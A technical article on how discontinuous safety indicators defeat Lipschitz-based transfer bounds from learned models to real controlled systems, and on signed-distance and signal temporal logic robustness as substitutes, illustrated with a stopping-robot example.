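# Discontinuous safety indicators and their Lipschitz substitutes in guarantees transferred from learned models

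## Why small model errors can flip a safety verdict

Safety verification means showing that a controlled system, such as a robot, an aircraft or a chemical plant, will stay out of certain states. Engineers usually prove this for a learned model, an approximation of the real system that they fit to data or simplify by hand, and then argue that the real system behaves enough like the model for the property to hold there too. This argument usually relies on a transfer bound, an inequality that limits how far a quantity on the real system can differ from the same quantity on the model.

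Many transfer bounds work only for a Lipschitz function, one whose value changes at most in proportion to the change in its input. Safety is usually a yes-or-no verdict, which is not Lipschitz because it can switch from safe to unsafe when a robot's path shifts by a millimetre and it hits a wall it would have missed.

### The system, the model and the safety indicator

A controlled stochastic system moves in steps. At step $k$ it is in a state $x_k$, a policy picks an action based on that state, and a transition kernel gives the probability distribution of the next state. The learned model has its own kernel, which differs somewhat from the real one, and it may also have its own states. For example, in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) train a small discrete model of an unknown environment and a map from real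 states to model states, so that they can verify a policy on the small model and transfer the result to the environment.

Let $U$ be the unsafe set, the states the system must never enter. The safety indicator $\mathbf{1}_U(x)$ equals 1 when $x$ lies in $U$ and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of being in $U$, so we can treat the probability of failure as the expectation of a function.

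Most tasks also have a goal. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the system reaches a target set $K$ without first entering $U$. Haesaert, Babuska and Abate (2014), in *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem*, write it for a horizon of $N$ steps entirely in indicators. With $S$ for the states that are neither unsafe nor in the target,

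$$r(x_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{N}\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{j-1}\mathbf{1}_{S}(x_i)\Big)\mathbf{1}_K(x_j)\Big].$$

The $j$-th term equals 1 only if the trajectory enters the target at step $j$ and has spent every earlier step in $S$, so at most one term counts. The same probability comes out of a backward recursion that starts from $V_N = 0$:

$$V_k(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}_K(x_{k+1}) + \mathbf{1}_S(x_{k+1})\,V_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \,\big|\, x_k = x\big].$$

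The jump therefore enters again at every step. Other versions of the problem also have this jump. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) drops the finite horizon and uses the arrival time at the target, which it sets to infinity if the trajectory leaves the safe set first. In continuous time, *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (2012) linked reach-avoid problems to optimal control with discontinuous payoffs, and *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) builds on that framework.

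### Measuring how wrong the model is

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the largest ratio of change in value to change in input, $L = \sup_{x \ne y} |f(x)-f(y)|/d(x,y)$, where $d$ is the distance between states. The safety indicator has no finite Lipschitz constant because two states a distance $\varepsilon$ apart on opposite sides of the boundary give a ratio of $1/\varepsilon$, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

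To compare two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$, take a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs outcomes $X$ of the model with outcomes $Y$ of the real system while leaving each side's own distribution intact. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance between partners that any coupling achieves:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf_{\text{couplings}} \mathbb{E}\,[d(X,Y)].$$

One can picture $P$ as a heap of earth and $W$ as the average distance a digger must shift it to make $Q$. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same number by another route. It equals the largest gap in expectation, $\mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(Y)]$, that any function with Lipschitz constant at most 1 can produce. Rescaling gives the inequality behind most of what follows:

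$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(Y)]\big| \le L\,W(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } L\text{-Lipschitz } f.$$

This direction of the theorem takes one line to prove. Under any coupling, the left side is at most $\mathbb{E}|f(X)-f(Y)|$, which is at most $L\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]$, and the optimal coupling makes $\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)]$ equal to $W$.

Transfer bounds extend this inequality from one step to many. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a model whose next-state distribution is always within Wasserstein distance $\Delta$ of the real one. They show that the discounted sum of future rewards differs between the two systems by at most

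$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma \bar K)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\bar K$ the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the two transition functions, and $K_R$ the Lipschitz constant of the reward. A reward that jumps at the edge of the unsafe set makes $K_R$ infinite, and the bound is then empty. Zhou, Song and Yüksel (2024), in *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity*, prove a similar bound for optimal control, and their basic assumptions already exclude a cost that is discontinuous in the state.

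The Lipschitz requirement is easy to overlook, even in work on safety. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the real safety cost of a policy trained in simulation by its simulated cost plus $\gamma L_C/(1-\gamma)$ times the simulator's average Wasserstein error. Here $L_C$ is the Lipschitz constant of the expected future cost as a function of the state, and the proof assumes that it is finite. The paper gives collisions with obstacles as an example of a cost. If that cost is 1 on contact and 0 elsewhere, the expected future cost also jumps at contact, because its first term is the immediate cost, unless the later terms happen to cancel the jump. The method kept a real race car and a real quadruped robot within their cost limits, while ordinary training over randomized simulators did not. These results are good evidence for the method, but they don't show that $L_C$ is finite.

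### The stopping robot

A robot drives along a straight track towards a wall and brakes. Let $x$ be the point, in metres, where it would come to rest if the wall were not there, and let the face of the wall be at $x = 1$. The robot touches or hits the wall when $x \geq 1$, so the unsafe set is $U = [1, \infty)$. The model predicts $x = 0.995$, but the true value is $1.005$, so an error of 1 cm makes a collision look like a safe stop.

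Neither system has any randomness, so each distribution puts all its probability on a single point. Only one coupling exists, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 m. By duality, any 1-Lipschitz quantity, such as the rest point itself, differs by at most 0.01 between the model and reality. The collision probability, however, is 0 on the model and 1 in reality.

Improving the model does not remove this problem. If the error shrinks to 1 mm, with rest points at 0.9995 m and 1.0005 m, the probabilities are still 0 and 1. A better model narrows the band of rest points in which the verdict can flip, but a flip inside that band still changes the probability by 1. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) gives a simple mathematical example with one point mass at 0, another at $\varepsilon$, and a loss equal to 1 on everything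 above 0. The expected losses are 0 and 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$.

A failure without the jump is much milder, as an example from As and colleagues shows. The system has three states, at positions 0, 1 and 2, and only position 1 has a cost. The simulators' error is at most $\varepsilon$ in Wasserstein distance, and the policy that looks best in simulation exceeds its cost limit in reality, but only by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. The costly state is one unit from each of the others, so its indicator is Lipschitz with constant 1. The robot's trouble arises because its possible positions run continuously up to the wall.

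### Total variation notices the difference and little else

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$. "The robot ends up in the unsafe set" is an event, so total variation bounds the change in collision probability with no continuity condition. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses the more general fact that the expectation of a function with values between 0 and $M$ changes by at most $M$ times the total variation distance, where $M = 1$ for an indicator.

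For the stopping robot, this bound is true but useless. The event "the robot stops at exactly 0.995" has probability 1 in the model and 0 in reality, so total variation is 1, its maximum, and the bound guarantees only that the real collision probability is at most 1. Total variation would also be 1 if the modelled and real stopping points differed by a nanometre, or if they differed slightly but were both about half a metre short of the wall.

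| Model's rest point | Real rest point | Wasserstein distance | Total variation | Collision probability, model and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 cm before the wall | 0.5 cm beyond | 0.01 m | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 50 cm before | 49 cm before | 0.01 m | 1 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.5 cm before | 3 m beyond | 3.005 m | 1 | 0 and 1 |

Asadi and colleagues make the same comparison with a system that randomly adds or subtracts a number $c_1$ and a model that uses $c_2$ instead. The total variation distance is 1 whenever the two sets of possible outcomes are disjoint, no matter how close they are, while the Wasserstein distance is $|c_1 - c_2|$.

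This problem is common in models learned from data. Suppose the real distribution has a density and the model is the list of $N$ observed outcomes, each with weight $1/N$. The event "the outcome is one of those $N$ values" has probability 1 under the model and 0 in reality, however large $N$ is. Under mild conditions, the Wasserstein distance between the model and the real distribution still shrinks as data accumulate, which is the reason Zhou and colleagues give for using it.

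On a discrete model, Delgrange and colleagues count any two different states as distance 1 apart, which makes Wasserstein distance equal to total variation and every indicator 1-Lipschitz. But their map from real to model states must preserve safety labels exactly, so two real states on opposite sides of the safety boundary must map to different model states, however close they are.

### Signed distance

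The obvious fix is to record how safe a state is as well as whether it is safe, using the signed distance $h(x)$. This is the distance from $x$ to the unsafe set when $x$ is safe, and minus the distance to the safe set when $x$ is unsafe. For the robot, $h(x) = 1 - x$.

Signed distance $h$ is 1-Lipschitz by the triangle inequality. If $x$ and $y are both safe, then $h(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the unsafe set, so $h(x) \le d(x,u) \le d(x,y) + d(y,u)$ for any unsafe state $u$. Choosing $u$ as close to $y$ as possible gives $h(x) \le d(x,y) + h(y)$, and swapping the two states gives the reverse. (*Expressive Power of Implicit Models* (2025) cites the unsigned version, that distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz, as a textbook fact.) The same argument works for two unsafe states. If $x$ is safe and $y$ is unsafe, the straight line between them crosses the boundary at some point $z$. Then $h(x)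 \le d(x,z)$ and $-h(y) \le d(z,y)$, and adding these gives $h(x) - h(y) \le d(x,y)$.

Signed distance therefore transfers well. The robot's signed distance is $+0.005$ in the model and $-0.005$ in reality, a drop of 0.01, which is the most the transfer bound allows. But whether the robot hits the wall depends on the sign of $h$, and the sign jumps at zero, in the same place and by the same amount as the indicator. The safety guarantee carries over to the real robot only if the model's margin exceeds its error, and here the margin is only 0.005 while the error is 0.01.

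Randomness adds another difficulty because the duality inequality controls the average of $h$, which can be positive even when failures are common. A robot that stops 1 m short of the wall half the time and overruns it by 10 cm the other half has a mean signed distance of $+0.45$ m but a collision probability of one half.

*Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026) addresses the undefined gradient caused by the indicator's jump. Its controller represents uncertainty about obstacles with a set of samples and must keep at least $m$ of them on the safe side. Instead of counting safe samples with the indicator, the paper takes the smallest signed margin in each group of $m$ samples and keeps the largest of those minima. The controller can differentiate this locally Lipschitz quantity, which is non-negative exactly when at least $m$ samples are on the safe side.

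### When the jump does no harm

The indicator causes trouble only for outcomes near the boundary, and signed distance makes that precise. Couple a model outcome $X$ with a real outcome $Y$, and suppose that exactly one of them is unsafe. Then $h(X)$ and $h(Y)$ lie on opposite sides of zero, so $|h(X)| \le |h(X) - h(Y)| \le d(X,Y)$. For any chosen width $\delta$, either $X$ was within $\delta$ of the boundary, or its partner is more than $\delta$ away. The second case has probability at most $W/\delta$ under the best coupling, since otherwise the average distance would exceed $W$. Therefore

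$$\big|P(X \in U) - P(Y \in U)\big| \le P\big(|h(X)| \le \delta\big) + \frac{W}{\delta}.$$

The first term involves only the model, so an engineer can compute it. If the model's robot stops 50 cm before the wall, the term is zero for every $\delta$ below 0.5 m, and with a Wasserstein error of 0.01 m the real collision probability is at most $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. The probability can be that high because the error is an average, so the real robot might match the model in 98% of runs and travel 50 cm too far in the other 2%. For the robot that stops 0.5 cm before the wall, the bound exceeds 1 for every choice of $\delta$, so it doesn't limit the collision probability.

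Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider the worst expected loss over all distributions within a Wasserstein distance of the data that shrinks as the data grow. They prove that this worst case converges to the true expected loss if the loss grows at most linearly and is upper semicontinuous. For an indicator, upper semicontinuity means that the unsafe set includes its boundary, as in the robot example, where contact counts as a collision. Convergence fails in their counterexample, where the unsafe set excludes its boundary and all the probability lies on that boundary. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't establish whether a 1 cm error is small enough. Its proof approximates the discontinuous loss from above by a sequence of Lipschitz functions, each with its own constant.

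### Ways around the jump

Most known remedies replace the safety indicator or the reach-avoid probability with a Lipschitz substitute. The others change the set or add an assumption.

- Signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on trajectories, can assign each trajectory a robustness, a signed number that is positive when the requirement holds and negative when it fails.
- An engineer can demand that the model stay some distance away from the unsafe set, or equivalently enlarge that set before computing its probability, as *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) does.
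- A ramp of finite width can replace the jump, and a barrier function, such as those in *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025), can stand in for the indicator when bounding the probability of reaching the unsafe set.
- Sufficiently noisy transitions allow a direct comparison of the safety probabilities, and *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) makes one over a finite horizon by way of total variation.
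- A discounted reach-avoid value, built from signed distances to the target and the unsafe set, can take the place of the probability.
- Where nobody can write down a distance to failure, a neural network can learn a margin from examples labelled safe or unsafe, and model error then eats into that margin, much as it does for the certificates on learned representations in *Latent Safety Filters* (2026).

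## Signal temporal logic robustness as a signed safety margin

The stopping robot's safety depends only on where it comes to rest, but most requirements cover a whole trajectory. For example, a robot may have to stay off the wall at every step and reach a goal before time runs out. Signal temporal logic (STL) expresses such a requirement as a formula, and the formula's robustness extends signed distance from single states to whole trajectories.

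### Formulas, truth and robustness

The smallest formula is an atom $\mu$, the statement that $g_\mu(x_t) \ge 0$, where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $g_\mu$ is a real-valued predicate function. Larger formulas combine atoms with "not", "and", "or", "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$) and "until" ($\mathcal U$):

$$\varphi ::= \mu \mid \neg\varphi \mid \varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2 \mid \varphi_1\vee\varphi_2 \mid \Box_I\varphi \mid \Diamond_I\varphi \mid \varphi_1\,\mathcal U_I\,\varphi_2$$

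The subscript $I$ is a time window measured from the time at which the formula is evaluated, so $\Box_{[0,20]}\varphi$ at time 5 covers times 5 to 25. Each operator has a truth condition and a matching rule for computing the robustness $\rho$.

| Formula | True at time $t$ when | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | $g_\mu(x_t) \ge 0$ | $g_\mu(x_t)$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is false at $t$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
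| $\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2$ | both are true at $t$ | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2$ | at least one is true at $t$ | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\Box_I\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every $t'$ in $t+I$ | $\min_{t'}\rho(\varphi,t')$ |
| $\Diamond_I\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some $t'$ in $t+I$ | $\max_{t'}\rho(\varphi,t')$ |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathcal U_I\,\varphi_2$ | $\varphi_2$ is true at some $t'$ in $t+I$, and $\varphi_1$ at every time from $t$ until just before $t'$ | $\max_{t'}\min\big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \min_{t\le s<t'}\rho(\varphi_1,s)\big)$ |

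"Every" in a truth condition becomes a minimum and "some" becomes a maximum. In continuous time, these are an infimum and a supremum. The robustness of a trajectory is the resulting value at time 0.

*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) worked out these rules for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Each atom stands for a region of the state space, and its robustness is the signed distance to the region's boundary, positive inside. Later papers, such as *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025), often use the value of the predicate function instead. Papers also differ slightly in how they define "until". *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives two versions. The default does not require $\varphi_1$ to hold at the present moment, and the alternative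 requires $\varphi_1$ to still hold when $\varphi_2$ becomes true.

"Until" also expresses the reach-avoid event, as $\neg\text{unsafe}\;\mathcal U\;\text{target}$.

### Five steps along a track

Keep the stopping robot's wall at $x = 1$ m, and give the robot a goal as well, the strip between 0.80 m and 0.94 m. Over five steps it must always avoid the wall and eventually reach the goal:

$$\varphi = \Box\,\neg\text{wall}\ \wedge\ \Diamond\,\text{goal}.$$

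The atom "wall" has robustness $x - 1$, so "not wall" has $1 - x$. The signed distance for the goal is $\min(x-0.80,\ 0.94-x)$.

| Step | Position (m) | Not wall | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

"Always" takes the smallest entry in the third column, 0.10, and "eventually" takes the largest in the fourth, 0.05. "And" takes the smaller of these two values, so the robustness is 0.05, or 5 cm.

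The reach-avoid formula $\neg\text{wall}\;\mathcal U\;\text{goal}$ has the same value but is computed differently. Arrival at step 3 contributes $\min(0.05, 0.30)$, arrival at step 4 contributes $\min(0.04, 0.15)$, and the larger result is 0.05. If the robot reaches the goal at step 3 and then rolls into the wall, the value of the until formula is still 5 cm, but the formula with "always" fails.

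### Why robustness is Lipschitz

Let $D$ be the largest distance between two trajectories $x$ and $y$ at any one time, $D = \max_t d(x_t, y_t)$. Let $L$ be the largest Lipschitz constant among the predicate functions in $\varphi$. Then

$$|\rho(\varphi,x,t) - \rho(\varphi,y,t)| \le L\,D \quad\text{for every } t.$$

With signed distances as atoms, $L = 1$.

The proof uses the fact that if two lists $a_1,\dots,a_m$ and $b_1,\dots,b_m$ differ by at most $c$ in each place, their minima also differ by at most $c$. To see this, let $b_j$ be the smallest of the $b$'s. Then $\min a \le a_j \le b_j + c = \min b + c$, and swapping the lists gives the other direction. Changing all the signs proves the same for maxima.

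The rest is induction on the structure of the formula. For an atom, $|g_\mu(x_t) - g_\mu(y_t)| \le L\,d(x_t,y_t) \le L\,D$. Negation flips the sign of both values and does not change the size of their difference. "And", "or", "always" and "eventually" take a minimum or maximum over values that, by the induction hypothesis, differ by at most $LD$ between the trajectories, so the fact applies. "Until" takes minima and then a maximum, so the fact applies twice.

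The Lipschitz constant does not grow with the length of the time window or the depth of nesting. Renganathan (2026), in *Temporal-Logical Stochastic Processes*, proves the bound for random trajectories with the same rule for constants, but leaves "until" for later. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2022) covers "until" for signed-distance atoms, and *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures* (2023) shows that every formula in its syntax has a Lipschitz robustness measure. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) allows the constant to depend on the formula's structure as well as its predicates, although the dependence on structure is unnecessary for these operators.

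Suppose the table came from a learned model, and the real robot's positions were 0.00, 0.41, 0.73, 0.90 and 0.98 m. The largest deviation from the model is 8 cm. The real run clears the wall by 2 cm and gets 4 cm inside the goal strip, so its robustness is 0.02. That is 3 cm below the model's 5 cm margin, a drop within the 8 cm that the bound allows. The robot succeeded, but the bound could not have guaranteed success in advance because the model's margin was smaller than the error.

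The bound compares positions at equal clock times, so a robot that follows the right path a second late can have a large $D$. The next section covers this problem. It also covers how to extend the comparison from one pair of trajectories to two random systems, which Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) do in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* by bounding the probability of a large $D$.

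### Rescaled and squared predicates

If $\rho$ is positive, every trajectory with $D < \rho/L$ also satisfies the formula. For a formula with one atom, the radius $\rho/L$ does not depend on units. For example, writing the wall predicate in centimetres, as $100(1-x)$, multiplies both $\rho$ and $L$ by 100.

With several atoms, the scale does matter. If the wall predicate is in centimetres and the goal predicate is in metres, the smallest wall value becomes 10, while the goal value and the robustness are still 0.05. But $L$ rises to 100, so the guaranteed radius falls from 5 cm to half a millimetre. Dividing each predicate function by its own Lipschitz constant before combining them restores the 5 cm radius.

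Squaring the distance causes a similar loss. *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a robot is too close to a person when the squared distance between them is below 0.25, which means within half a metre. At distance $r$ from a person who stands still, the margin is therefore $r^2 - 0.25$, whereas signed distance would give $r - 0.5$. The two margins always have the same sign, but the slope of $r^2$ is $2r$, so the predicate has no Lipschitz constant on the whole plane, and has constant 10 in a space where $r$ stays below 5 m. At $r = 0.6$ m the squared margin is 0.11, and dividing it by 10 gives a guaranteed radius of 1.1 cm, although the real clearance is 10 cm.

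### Soundness, zero and the true distance to violation

Robustness is sound, meaning that a positive value implies that the formula is true and a negative value implies that it is false. A value of zero implies neither. If the robot comes to rest touching the wall, "always not wall" is false and has robustness 0. If the designers had allowed contact and written the atom as $1 - x \ge 0$, the formula would be true, again with robustness 0. Fainekos and Pappas explain that signed distance does not record whether a region contains its boundary. Ilyes and colleagues state that a formula holds if and only if their version of robustness is positive, but when $f(x) = 0$, the formula $\neg(f(x) > 0)$ is true and its robustness is 0.

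Fainekos and Pappas compare recursively computed robustness with the true distance to violation, the smallest $D$ that separates a trajectory from one on which the formula is false. Soundness and the Lipschitz bound together imply that the robustness never exceeds this distance. Let the atoms be signed distances and suppose $\rho(\varphi,x) = r > 0$. Any trajectory $y$ that violates $\varphi$ has $\rho(\varphi,y) \le 0$, so $r \le \rho(\varphi,x) - \rho(\varphi,y) \le D$, where $D$ is the distance between $x$ and $y$.

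However, the recursive value can be too small. In an example from the same paper, a signal stays at 0 and must always lie in $(-1,2)$ or in $(-2,1)$. It is 1 away from the nearest edge of each interval, so the robustness is the maximum of 1 and 1, which is 1. But the two intervals together cover $(-2,2)$, so the signal can move by almost 2 before it violates the formula. If the regions are $[0,\infty)$ and $(-\infty,0]$, no signal can violate the formula, but the robustness at 0 is still 0. This happens because the rule for "or" measures the distance to each region's edge separately, and an edge may lie inside the other region. "Eventually" and "until" also take maxima, so they can understate the margin in the same way.

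The loss does not affect the basic safety requirement. Fainekos and Pappas prove that if a formula uses only "and" and "always" on atoms or negated atoms, and the trajectory satisfies it, then robustness equals the true distance to violation. For "always avoid the unsafe set", robustness is the trajectory's smallest distance to that set, so requiring at least $r$ means staying in the safe set eroded by $r$. This is a practical reason to describe the unsafe set obstacle by obstacle, because "avoid A and avoid B" gives the full margin, while "stay in corridor C or corridor D" can understate it where the corridors overlap.

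### Kinks are not jumps

Robustness on sampled trajectories is continuous when the predicate functions are continuous, because minima and maxima of continuous functions are continuous. If the predicate functions are also Lipschitz, the bound above limits how fast robustness can change. Ilyes and colleagues are therefore wrong, in this setting, to call robustness "a highly discontinuous function" when they explain why others smooth it.

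Robustness has kinks, where it is continuous but not differentiable. The goal margin $\min(x-0.80,\ 0.94-x)$ rises with slope 1 to a peak of 0.07 at $x = 0.87$, then falls with slope −1. Kinks make gradient-based optimization harder, and so does the fact that robustness usually depends on only one atom at one time. In the five-step run, it depends on the position at step 3, and small changes to the other four positions have no effect.

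Robustness can still be discontinuous if the quantity in an atomic predicate is discontinuous. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use predicates that count the robots in a region, and the robustness is the count minus the required number. This works well for their robots, which move between the nodes of a graph. If the positions were continuous, moving a robot one millimetre across the region's edge would change the count by 1, so the count would be discontinuous, like the safety indicator.

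### Soft minimum and soft maximum

To remove the kinks, engineers commonly replace the maximum of $m$ numbers by

$$\operatorname{smax}_k(v_1,\dots,v_m) = \frac1k\log\sum_{i=1}^m e^{k v_i},$$

where $k > 0$ sets the sharpness. Let $M$ be the largest of the numbers. The sum contains the term $e^{kM}$, and none of its $m$ terms is larger, so it lies between $e^{kM}$ and $m\,e^{kM}$. Taking logarithms and dividing by $k$ gives

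$$M \le \operatorname{smax}_k(v) \le M + \frac{\log m}{k}.$$

The soft minimum is $-\operatorname{smax}_k(-v)$, and it lies below the true minimum by at most the same amount. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) states both bounds. For "always" over 100 time steps, the bound guarantees an error below 1 cm once $k$ exceeds about 460 per metre.

The soft minimum and soft maximum are also 1-Lipschitz with respect to the largest change in any input, because their partial derivatives are positive and add up to 1. A transfer bound therefore holds for the smooth version with the same constant. The soft minimum underestimates the true minimum, which is cautious. The soft maximum overestimates the true maximum, which is dangerous because it can overstate the safety margin.

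A second robot moves from 0.00 to 0.40 to 0.79 m and stays there for the last two steps, 1 cm short of the goal. The true robustness is −0.01. With $k = 20$, all three steps at 0.79 m contribute to the sum, which raises the soft maximum for "eventually goal" to +0.045. The value for the whole formula is +0.040, although the robot never reaches its goal.

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smooth measure sound if a positive value implies positive true robustness, and reverse-sound if a negative value implies negative true robustness. The plain smooth measure has neither property except in the limit of infinite sharpness. Chevallier and colleagues proved soundness for their smooth semantics in the proof assistant Isabelle, but their theorem also concerns the limit, so it doesn't guarantee the correct sign at the smoothing level an engineer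 uses.

Soundness is restored if the smooth maximum also underestimates the true maximum. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) subtracts the worst-case error, $\log 2/k$, from each two-term soft maximum. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) uses a different smooth maximum that never exceeds the true one. An average with weights proportional to $e^{kv_i}$ has this property, since no average exceeds its largest input. Both methods require negations to apply only to atoms, because negating an underestimate gives an overestimate. Standard rewriting rules can always put a formula in this form.

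The values below are for the two robots, with $k = 20$ and a soft minimum for "and" and "always" in each smooth version.

| Treatment of "eventually" | Robot that reaches the goal | Robot that stops 1 cm short |
|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum and maximum | 0.050 | −0.010 |
| Soft maximum | 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Soft maximum minus $\log 5/k$ | −0.008 | −0.037 |
| Weighted average | 0.024 | −0.012 |

The shifted version rejects both robots, including the one that succeeds. Raising $k$ to 100 lifts the successful robot's value to 0.037. The weighted average gives both robots the correct sign at $k = 20$, but its Lipschitz constant is above 1. With two inputs, the constant is about 1.2 for any $k$, and it grows with the number of inputs, so a transfer bound must include it as a factor.

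Smith and Leahy write that methods based on smooth robustness give up soundness. This is true of the plain soft maximum, but not of versions that underestimate robustness. *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) reports the same sign error for a softmax approximation and avoids it with a sparse softmax, which approximates the maximum over a subset of the values. The "until" operator is harder to smooth efficiently. The fast parallel method in *ScanSTL* (2026) depends on an algebraic law that holds for exact minima and maxima but not for soft ones, so the software offers smooth "until" only as a slower reference.

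### Versions for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to earn a high reward. Robustness is difficult to use as that reward because it depends on the trajectory's history, while standard algorithms assume a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, add an automaton that records the relevant history. Their policies reached higher robustness and satisfied the formula more often than policies trained with earlier robustness-based rewards. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) bounds the final robustness of unfinished episodes with an interval.

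*Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* uses the soft maximum and then drops the logarithm from the reward, on the grounds that a logarithm is monotone. Dropping it preserves the ranking of single trajectories but can change the ranking of policies in a random environment. For example, a policy that always gets robustness $\rho = 1$ has a higher average robustness than one that gets 0 or 1.9 with equal chance, but the second policy has the higher average $e^\rho$, 3.8 to 2.7.

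Other proposals change the semantics to reward more than the worst part of a requirement. With a minimum, an improvement anywhere else earns nothing, a difficulty known as the shadowing problem. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, average over subformulas and times. When all $n$ parts are positive on a scale from −1 to 1, "and" has the value

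$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^n (1+\rho_i)\Big)^{1/n} - 1.$$

Otherwise, the score is the average of the values, with every positive value replaced by 0. Values of 0.1 and 0.9 score 0.45, compared with 0.1 under the classical rule. The sign is still sound, but the score is no longer a safe radius, because a disturbance of 0.1 can break the first part. The score is also discontinuous. If the second value stays at 0.9 while the first falls toward 0, the score approaches 0.38, then jumps to 0 when the first value reaches 0. This semantics therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the transfer argument fails at the boundary between satisfying and violating the specification.

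Singh and Saha (2025), in *Reward Generation for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Formal Specifications*, give up soundness instead. Their "and" takes the sum of the values, subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap $\delta$ between the largest and the smallest, and divides by $n$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^n\rho_i - \delta\,\operatorname{erf}(\mu\delta)\Big).$$

Here erf is the Gaussian error function, which rises from 0 towards 1, $\mu$ is a tuning parameter, and a smooth approximation replaces $\delta$. With the exact gap and $\mu = 0.3$, a safety value of −0.1 and a progress value of 1 combine to about +0.25, so an unsafe run can earn a positive reward. Singh and Saha argue that this is acceptable in training, since even a specification too strict to satisfy can guide a policy towards good behaviour. Their controllers outperformed those trained with the other semantics on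 simulated walking and hopping tasks. They used their semantics for training but still measured safety with the classical robustness, and a transferred guarantee should do the same.

They also cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no definition of "and" can be sound, smooth and idempotent at once, where idempotent means that equal inputs $v$ give the output $v$. The soft minimum is smooth and underestimates the true minimum, so it is not idempotent, and two inputs equal to $v$ give $v - (\log 2)/k$.

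Ilyes and colleagues study robots that replan as they move. Their example robot starts 10 cm from two obstacles, which caps the classical robustness of every later plan at 0.1 and removes any reason to give a nearby person more room. Their robustness-to-go replaces the value of each past atom with plus infinity if the atom held and minus infinity if it did not. With this change, the robot's closest approach to the person rose from 0.13 m to 0.79 m. These distances are presumably measured from the edge of the half-metre zone around the person, since a plan inside the zone would violate the formula. The infinities reintroduce a discontinuity in the past part of the trajectory. This is harmless if the robot's past is known exactly, but a small error in determining whether it touched an obstacle can change the value from one infinity to the other.

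### What the number leaves out

Classical robustness depends only on the worst moment, not on how long or how often violations occur. A robot that enters a forbidden zone by 2 cm scores −0.02 whether it stays there for one step or an hour. Lindemann and colleagues consider a delivery robot that must visit two regions in order and avoid two others. One of its six trajectories crosses a forbidden region and scores −0.15, one barely avoids it and scores 0.01, and the other four take different paths but all score 0.25.

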